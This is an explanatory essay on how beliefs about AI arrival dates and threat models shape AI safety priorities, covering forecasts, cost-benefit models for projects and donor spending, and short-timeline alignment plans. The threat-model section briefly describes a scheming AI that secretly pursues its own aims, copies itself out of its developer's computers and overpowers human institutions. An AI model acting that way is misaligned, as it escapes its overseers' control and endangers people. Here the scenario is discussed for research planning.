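# Timelines and Threat Models: What Sets Priorities in AI Safety

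## What are timeline beliefs and threat-model beliefs?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The field includes engineers at AI companies, academics, staff of independent research groups, people who draft laws and treaties, and the foundations that fund many of them. They have far more possible projects than time or money, and their choices depend partly on two kinds of belief. Timeline beliefs are about when very powerful AI will arrive, and threat-model beliefs are about how it would cause harm. People in the field disagree about both, and it is an open question which disagreement has more effect on what researchers work on and what funders support.

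### Timelines as distributions

The event in question is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, or to take control of it. Forecasters also use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which means AI far beyond them, but they draw these lines in different places. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, prefers to forecast the point of dramatic change to civilisation. His reason, given in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is that most plans need to produce results before that point, because the upheaval is likely to disrupt anything that comes to fruition later. A project's payoff delay is the time between starting it and the point at which it can reduce risk.

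A timeline belief is a probability distribution over the arrival date. People often reduce it to a single year, and Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo to show what this loses. Kokotajlo directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. In the spring of 2026, he forecast when AI would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

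Kokotajlo thought there was a one in ten chance of arrival within about a year and a one in ten chance of a wait longer than 25 years. That range is much wider than the 2029 to 2031 that someone who heard only "2030" would probably picture. Ord sorts the same forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a one in three chance of preparing for the right one.

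The shape of the distribution also explains some apparent disagreements. One person might stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously if it happened, while another stresses that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord's own distribution fits both claims, and he suspects that much of the argument over timelines is between people describing different parts of the same distribution.

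### Arrival and takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. This is separate from the arrival date. One person can expect human-level AI in 2028 and a decade of gradual improvement afterwards, while another doesn't expect it until 2040 but thinks AI will far surpass human level within months of that.

The AI Futures Project forecasts arrival and takeoff separately. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) begin with a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They then estimate how long it would take to get from there to "top-expert-dominating" AI, the level in Kokotajlo's forecast above. In August 2026, they moved the expected arrival slightly earlier. They also forecast a somewhat slower takeoff, because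 they had begun to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

In late October 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, was about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence. The middle half of the probability ranged from about eight months to almost ten years. This much uncertainty matters for safety work because only a slow takeoff would give people years to watch flawed systems fail and correct them.

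### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and each uses its own definition of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the earliest. When it published its August update, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, according to a reader's comment under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and his co-author Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. By November Kokotajlo's forecast was earlier still. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI systems improve their own successors, in 2027. The Metaculus community's median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with half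 the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, such a system must, among other things, pass a very hard Turing test and have the robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The latest dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster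 (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047.

The conditions attached to these numbers matter as much as the definitions. The institute asked for a date assuming that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that 80% likely. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's view, including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen moves the median date to somewhere in the later 2050s. Lifland and his co-authors instead forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no governments stepping in to slow it down. They adopted this rule only in August, after finding that they had been unclear about it and that some of them had been making different assumptions. Their dates are therefore earlier than the ones they would give if they allowed for possible regulation.

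Weaker milestones are expected sooner. The Metaculus median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. To qualify, a single system must perform a set of tasks that an ordinary college graduate finds easy. The examples in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* include solving the mathematics part of a college entrance test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game. Either milestone could be reached without transforming the world.

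The early forecasts moved even earlier in November, on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. The magazine also reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but puts the chance of AI being able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. Company leaders have shortened their forecasts too. In October Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated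 that AGI was two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

Past accuracy does not settle who is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, but AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it most, which is a reason to treat a median of 2050 with some suspicion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than the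 popular projections imply. Todd and Naam can both be correct, because forecasters may have underestimated progress on tests that overstate what AI does in an ordinary research job.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted in a few years. In her April 2025 essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (Toner 2025, *Rising Tide*), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin at once. People with "long" timelines answered that they saw no sign of it coming in the next 30 years. Ord notes in his summary of the essay for Forethought that many of the firmest holders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is roughly what "short" used to mean. Readers of older arguments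 for or against work suited to short timelines therefore have to check which dates the author had in mind. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum thread with the essay's opening, objected that the shift had happened only in technology circles, and said that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed aloud at the idea that AI might soon replace them.

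### Threat models: route and likelihood

A threat-model belief combines a route to harm, meaning who or what does the harm and by what steps, with the likelihood that the harm occurs. Many AI safety researchers fear takeover, a route in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. This might happen through scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that differ from its developers'. In other routes, people use AI to do harm, or a faulty system causes harm that nobody intended.

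People can easily agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is but disagree about how it would happen. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of one this century at 10%. The first expects a scheming model to copy itself out of its developer's computers, gather resources and overpower human institutions. The second expects a small group to use an obedient model to design a pathogen. The first researcher wants tests that reveal hidden aims. Those tests would do almost nothing to stop people from misusing an obedient model, so the second wants limits on what models will explain about viruses, and better detection of outbreaks.

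The 10% figure is realistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it is the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. Like timelines, such probabilities depend on how the event is defined. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A takeover that killed fewer people would not count, so someone who fears a largely bloodless takeover could give a low probability and still be deeply worried.

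Forecasters in the same survey also assessed routes to much smaller disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They most often expected these to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon lower. These answers provide little evidence about which route would lead to a catastrophe on the larger scale.

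Timelines and threat models are separate beliefs, but a person's timeline can affect their threat model. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 2% when assuming slow AI progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both reasoned that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Someone who changes their estimate of when advanced AI will arrive may therefore also change their estimate of the danger, and either change could explain a later shift in their work.

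### Cruxes, and how to test for them

Even a large disagreement may make no difference to anyone's work. A claim is a belief crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change another of their beliefs, and an action crux if it would change what they do.

Suppose Ana expects transformative AI in 2028 and Boris expects it in 2040. Both think scheming is the main danger, and both know how to build, in six months, a test that catches a model lying about its aims. Ana builds one because she has no time for anything slower, and Boris builds one because his later research will depend on it. If Boris persuaded Ana that she had 12 more years, she might become more hopeful about governments and lower her estimate of the danger, which would make the date a belief crux for her. She would still build the test, so the date is not an action crux.

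Carla and Dmitri both expect transformative AI in 2030, but they work against each other because they fear different threats. Carla fears scheming and joins an AI company to make its models follow instructions reliably. Dmitri fears that the company's leaders will use obedient AI to seize power, so he campaigns to stop the company from building such AI. The threat model is an action crux here, because Dmitri would have reason to drop his campaign if he came to share Carla's view of the danger.

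Real disagreements share some of these features. In the comments under the August update, a reader worried that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging. One of the authors replied that medians of one day and ten days away would have very similar implications for action, despite the tenfold difference. He added that a one-year gap matters more when the dates are near than when they are a decade away. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, whereas Ord thinks the field probably underrates projects that need five years or more. The commenter's reason was leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if a particular scenario turns out to be real, regardless of its probability. The commenter argued that if AI comes soon, the danger will be greater, and the world will look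 much as it does now, which makes it easier to aim work at the problem.

Three tests help show which kind of belief sets priorities. The first is how much a project's value changes when a belief changes, which bears on what a belief *should* change. For example, a project might pay off at the end of 2028 but be worthless if AI arrives earlier. Kokotajlo's spring forecast puts the chance of arrival by then at 27%, so the project keeps about 73% of its value. If that chance rose to 50%, the project would lose about a third of its remaining value. If instead the harm it prevents were half as likely as its backers thought, it would lose half. These results depend on the numbers chosen.

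The second test is what decision-makers say would change their minds. Funders sometimes publish the conditions under which they would spend differently, and researchers can ask forecasters which facts would change their forecasts. However, people may be wrong about what would change their minds, and they don't have to act on a stated condition until it is met.

The third test is to look at what else changed when the belief changed. This gives the most direct evidence of influence, but beliefs about dates and dangers often change together. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. His warning includes a time frame, a likelihood and at least two possible outcomes. If a researcher heard it and changed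 projects the next day, an observer could not tell from the change alone which of these had been persuasive.

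## How does the expected arrival date change the value of a project?

Some projects can reduce risk within months, while others take years. A treaty that countries are still negotiating when transformative AI arrives may do no good, so people who expect an early arrival have a reason to prefer faster projects.

### Will the work be ready in time?

A project's expected value is a sum over possible arrival dates. For each date, we multiply the probability that AI arrives then by the project's leverage, the good it would do in that scenario. Dates that come before the project pays off add nothing. In symbols:

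V = Σ p(t) × s(t) × L(t)

p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in period t, s(t) is 1 if the project produces its benefits before then and 0 otherwise, and L(t) is the leverage.

Suppose for now that leverage is the same for every date, so a project's value depends only on whether it delivers results in time. Ord's essay for Forethought split Kokotajlo's spring forecast by presidential term (28%, 35%, 13% and 24%), which lets us compare slow projects with one that delivers results immediately.

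| Project pays off from | Chance that it is in time | How good it must be to match an immediate project |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 times as good |
| January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 times as good |
| January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 times as good |

A project that pays off from January 2033 must be about twice as good as one that pays off from January 2029 to have the same expected value (72 ÷ 37 = 1.95). Some slow projects can be that much better, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

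Ord's own dates are later, so he discounts slow work much less. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, he thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. He sees about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its value.

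On Kokotajlo's forecast, a book begun in spring 2026 would have a 37% to 50% chance of being in time. Someone who switched from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's would therefore lower their estimate of the book's value by 38% to 54%. The two medians are eight years apart, and switching from Ord's to Kokotajlo's lowers the book's estimated value about as much as halving the estimate of the harm it would prevent.

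Most changes of mind are smaller. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30% (Greenblatt 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). For a project due at the start of 2029, the chance of being in time would have fallen from about 85% to slightly over 70%, reducing the project's value by about a sixth. The same 15-point increase takes a larger share of the value of slower projects. If Kokotajlo's probability of arrival before January 2033 rose from 63% to 78%, a project due then would lose about 40% of its value.

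This calculation assumes that a project is worth nothing if it finishes late, which undervalues many projects. A programme that trains researchers may produce a few good ones in its first year, and some work will still be useful after AI arrives. The calculation also assumes equal leverage, which is a larger weakness because most of the argument about short timelines concerns leverage.

### Which arrival dates deserve extra weight?

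The debate about timing began when most people expected a long wait. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With more than 25 years to go, he worried about what he called nearsightedness, meaning that researchers could not yet tell what form the danger would take and might easily work on the wrong one. He thought that specific research done then could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. An hour spent building the movement, by contrast, might produce a hundred hours of future work. He recommended first growing the movement, training people and choosing a direction, and doing more of the technical research in later decades.

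The same reasoning leads to different advice for someone who expects AI in 2030. They can already study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and growth has little time to compound.

Delaney's more recent *What timelines to act on* gives four reasons to concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people will have started work on the problem by then, so each contributes more. Planners can predict the situation better, because the companies, methods and political leaders will probably be much the same as now. If the overall danger is low, much of it probably lies in unusually early arrivals, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should prepare for those. Finally, switching from a short-timelines plan to a long-timelines plan is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to reconsider.

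Delaney also lists reasons to focus on scenarios where AI arrives later. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as certain international agreements and movement building, cannot be rushed at the end because it has to happen in sequence or builds on its own growth. A future US administration may be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration. If the overall danger is very high, humanity's best chances may lie in these later scenarios. The very best futures may also need more preparation, although a long wait makes it more likely that China or another autocracy will lead AI development.

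The option to switch later helps only with work that can wait. Someone who spends 2027 and 2028 on emergency measures can start a long research programme in 2029, but they can't recover two years of lost growth in a new field.

The arguments about low and high danger are both correct, and which one applies depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people prepare more. A little extra preparation then raises that chance by an amount proportional to Q × (1 − Q), where Q is the current chance. The increase is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and very small when either is almost certain.

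An optimist might give humanity an 80% chance if AI comes early and a 98% chance if it comes late. Extra effort then does about eight times as much good in the early scenario (0.16 against 0.02). A pessimist might put the same chances at 1% and 20%, in which case extra effort does about 16 times as much good in the late scenario. The two could agree on the probability of each date and still prepare for different ones because they disagree about the danger.

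Delaney thinks the reasons to concentrate on early arrival are a bit stronger overall. He suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival. That date is around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's spring forecast and somewhere between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. Delaney admits the rule is very simple, and he wouldn't apply it to everyone. He thinks people at leading AI developers and in important government jobs should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all share the same forecast.

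### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed attempt to compare leverage across dates is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development, leaving aside how likely each one is.

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably have built it. Better software will drive rapid progress, and governments will have done little to prepare. AI safety groups will be fairly rich from investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well in time. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have taken the lead, China may be ahead, and society will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, China and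 the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff will probably be slower, so people may have time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour for safety work.

MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish two ways a project can do good. Its "takeover impact" is the amount by which it reduces the chance of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Its "trajectory impact" is the amount by which it improves a future without takeover, such as by preventing a coup, multiplied by the chance that no takeover occurs. The value of each kind of success therefore depends on the other. For example, preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then use AI to seize power permanently.

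To compare the value of futures without takeover, each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on things having gone well in the rows above it. The result is on a scale where 0 is the value of a future under AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
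|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war and pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
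| Product, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The fourth row covers cases where people lock in their values too early, adopt corrupted ones, or fail to make deals that would have benefited everyone.

Taylor's estimates for the top row change with the date. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with about a 50% chance that power then becomes extremely concentrated. The combined risk is about 24% (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50), which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. Most of that risk comes from an American coup. By 2045, she puts the risk of an American coup at only 7%, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%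 and accounts for almost all the danger.

On Taylor's printed figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as it is if AI arrives in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Compared with arrival in 2045, arrival in 2035 makes that future worth 1.93 times as much on Taylor's figures and 1.58 times as much on MacAskill's. Taylor's 1.93 appears to contain a mistake, because her four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40), not the printed 0.14. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 1.75 but does not change her ranking of the dates.

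The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mostly from the least certain guesses. The row on extreme concentration of power raises Taylor's result by 5%, the row on values by 14%, and the row on reflection and bargaining by 10%. For MacAskill, the increases are 8%, 22% and 21%. Taylor calls her figures in the last two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure of the last row, so the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are less exact than they look.

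If we accept Taylor's figures anyway, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. This threshold assumes that the two scenarios are equally likely. Suppose a researcher could achieve a two-point reduction in 2027 and a one-point reduction in 2035. The early work is then worth 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 and the later work 1 × 0.27 = 0.27. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the relative value of the later work doubles to 0.54, which exceeds the 0.42 for the early work.

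A later arrival gives people more resources to work with. Effective altruism, a movement that has provided much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. The forum version of the note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* takes this range from estimates of the movement's membership between 2015 and 2020 and its funding between 2015 and 2021. At those rates, resources would multiply by between 2 and 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and by between 6 and 56 over the 18 years to 2045. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the danger and spend money on it, so fewer excellent opportunities would be left.

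Forethought's authors therefore give different advice to different people. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now will meet the threshold and should therefore focus on early arrival. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because if AI arrives by 2027, there won't be enough skilled people to make good use of tens of billions of dollars. With more time, donors can build organisations gradually, and later they may be able to pay for research done by AIs that humans can control. The authors expect takeover to be less likely if AI arrives late, so they tentatively advise people who want to improve a future without takeover to plan for 2045. They are unsure whether such improvements will become easier or harder.

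MacAskill and Taylor at first expected later arrival to mean a better future, but they had underestimated how much a longer wait would help China. They now say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Their more lasting point is that anyone comparing arrival dates should ask how much a success would be worth as well as how achievable it is.

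### The timing of important decisions

All these calculations use the arrival of advanced AI as a deadline. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026), an employee of the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes replacing the deadline with a distribution over the times when people make the decisions that matter most for the outcome. tlevin explains that people have probably already made some of these decisions, and will make others after very powerful AI arrives, when they decide what to do with it.

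Greenblatt, whose views on capabilities tlevin largely adopts, gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. He weights the importance of decisions considerably later: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that.

For example, tlevin imagines someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years of ordinary work.

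With Greenblatt's weights, the degree scores higher than going straight to work. If the student misses everything before 2029, the totals for the period up to 2036 are 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 for the degree and 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work.

Then tlevin adjusts for leverage, citing neglect and predictability, as Delaney does. tlevin proposes multiplying the weight before 2029 by three and dividing the weight after 2036 by three. The weights for the four periods, rescaled to total 100%, are then 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these new weights, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

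The result depends almost entirely on the multiplier. The degree stops being the better choice once the multiplier for the early period exceeds 1.2, well below the three that tlevin uses. With a multiplier of three, Greenblatt's 15% would have to drop to about 6% before the degree became the better choice again. The student would therefore learn more from a good estimate of leverage than from a slightly better forecast of dates.

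The estimate of leverage is poor. The multipliers come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and *Timelines to what?* says they may be totally wrong. It also doesn't advise everyone against degrees. A master's is fairly flexible and still helps if the early scenarios don't happen. Research aimed at a distant arrival date is a worse bet, because the researcher also has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

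### How fast should donors spend?

Donors can invest their money and give more later, but they may wait too long. Michael Dickens, a donor and writer on charitable giving, built a simple model of this choice in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, a single fund represents all donors and decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if they haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. If they have, humanity survives and they can enjoy whatever money is left.

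In this model, the donors should spend faster if the expected date is earlier, but the rates are low. If the median date is around 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the best rate is zero for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

The low rates depend heavily on the value of leftover money. When Dickens gave it no value in an earlier draft, the best plan was to spend much faster, sometimes everything at once. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) plans his own giving and assumes that his money would be useless after a "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. He starts from the idea that he would give equal amounts each year if he knew the date. If he thought that five years and ten years were equally likely,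 he would plan half his money for each case, giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five.

With a median of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, Dickens should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The first-year rate is four times the highest rate in his earlier model. The median is only three years shorter than in the ten-year case, so most of the increase probably comes from the different assumptions. The new model also leaves out investment returns. Delaney objected in the comments that funds betting on AI might reasonably earn 50% to 100% a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens replied that a few years of high returns are no evidence that they will continue, and that he generally assumes 5%.

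Neither of Dickens's models gives much detail about how difficult AI safety might be. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, vary the difficulty and the date together. Their fund can buy research or influence over AI developers, and both add to a stock of "preparedness". The chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year depends on preparedness through an S-shaped curve. The fund tries to maximise the following quantity:

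U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for arrival at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success at that time, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, which allows for other disasters that could make the work useless. This has the same structure as the earlier sum for a single project, but a gradual chance of success replaces the simple test of being in time. Cook and Corlouer found these approximate spending rates for the years from 2022 to 2030:

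| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% a year | 15% a year |
| Medium | 30% a year | 12% a year | 10% a year |
| Hard | 35% a year | 8% a year | 5% a year |

The post gives slightly different figures for the hard case elsewhere, but the pattern is the same. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is further off. The S-shaped curve probably explains why. A fund facing a hard problem with plenty of time can save until it can reach the steep part of the curve, where each dollar achieves more, while a fund with eight years left has to try now.

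In this model, the arrival date affects the best spending rate more than the difficulty of the problem does. Moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2050 lowers the best rate by 10 percentage points if the problem is easy and by 30 if it is hard. Changing the difficulty from easy to hard changes the rate by about 10 points, whatever the date. The model can be used to decide how fast to spend, but not whether to prepare for scheming or for a human coup, because it counts any kind of success equally.

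Cook and Corlouer also asked when a fund should prepare for a date it doesn't consider the most likely. They seldom found it worthwhile to save for a late arrival when the median was early. Fast spending could make sense even with a median of 2050, if research was a poor substitute for influence and influence would soon become more expensive or fade quickly. Cook estimated that influence over AI developers loses half its value in less than three years.

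These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model also ignores safety research funded by others, which the post describes as the model's biggest weakness for long timelines. The starting capital soon went out of date. Cook based it on a 2022 estimate of $32.3 billion for effective altruism as a whole, and $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the post appeared. In this model, a poorer fund should spend more slowly because it needs longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

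*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes a second version of its model, in which a community builds up its capacity and then uses it for direct work. In this version, the most intense effort comes after the most likely arrival date. One commenter on the forum copy found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. They also thought that a 2% yearly risk from other disasters was far too high.

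Two months later, Cook (2022) used the model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate how much a funder gains from better timelines. Cook found that a funder who went from being nearly certain of a median around 2039 to being nearly certain of 2027, and changed their spending accordingly, would increase the chance of success by about 40% relative to its previous level. The opposite change would increase it by about 20%.

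Changing the probability given to either forecast by less than 10 percentage points brought little or no benefit, and even moving from 40% to 60% brought very little. A funder who already takes both early and late arrival seriously would therefore gain little from more debate about whether the median should be a year earlier.

### Why spread the work across dates?

Even if fast projects were better on average, the whole field would not have to choose them, because extra money usually buys less and less progress on any one kind of work. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a guess that doubling the research budget increases yearly progress by only about 23%. Suppose that this applies separately to fast and slow research. If a field that spent its whole budget on fast research moved a tenth of the money to slow research, it would lose about 3% of its fast progress and get half the slow progress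 that the entire budget could have bought.

Ord argues for this sort of portfolio in his essay for Forethought. He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, because society is least ready for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early dates. He thinks they undervalue work such as founding research fields and organisations, training students, doctoral study and careers in government. He cites Giving What We Can as an example of slow growth. He and MacAskill started it in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity, and it took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

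Ord also expects the world to be very different if AI arrives late. By 2035, the leading AI companies could have gone bankrupt, China could have its own advanced chip industry, and voters facing mass unemployment might accept rules that look impossible now. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would lose much of their value. In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten. He agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer people to specialise in different arrival dates so that the field as a whole covers the range.

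Nobody seems to know how the field's effort is divided. Ord says that the full portfolio is hard to see and that he isn't sure his suspicion is right. tlevin, who gives early dates much more weight than Ord does, thinks the current division may be close to right. Delaney suggests that someone should measure how the effort is divided.

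## What does writing on short timelines tell people to do, and to stop doing?

People who have written plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years usually recommend improving existing methods and dropping research that would take a decade. But even those who assume almost the same deadline recommend very different work, depending on what they fear and whom they expect to act.

### Karnofsky's nearcast

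An early example is Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). Karnofsky, who then helped to run the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used a method he called nearcasting, which meant answering strategic questions as if the key events were about to happen in a world much like today's. He assumed an early date mainly because people can picture the near future in more detail than a distant one, and can ask afterwards how their answers would change if AI took longer.

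The forum post *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* summarises his set-up. An imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, by training a model with human feedback on many different tasks. It has between six months and two years to act.

Karnofsky wrote about alignment, the work of giving AI systems aims that match their developers'. His basic approach was to train systems to be honest, legible (so that people can follow their reasoning) and corrigible (so that they accept correction). In *Response to Holden’s alignment plan*, a critic accepted the early date but objected that these remedies seemed too similar to the tools people have long used to build institutions. In the critic's view, few of those institutions have made human extinction less likely. The objection would still apply if the date were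 2050.

Researchers can also use nearcasting to rank research. The 2023 talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* described what developers would probably do if they made a decent attempt at alignment fairly soon, and how those methods might fail. It then used this description to judge directions for technical research. By that standard, research looks better if it fixes a likely failure in a method that developers are about to use.

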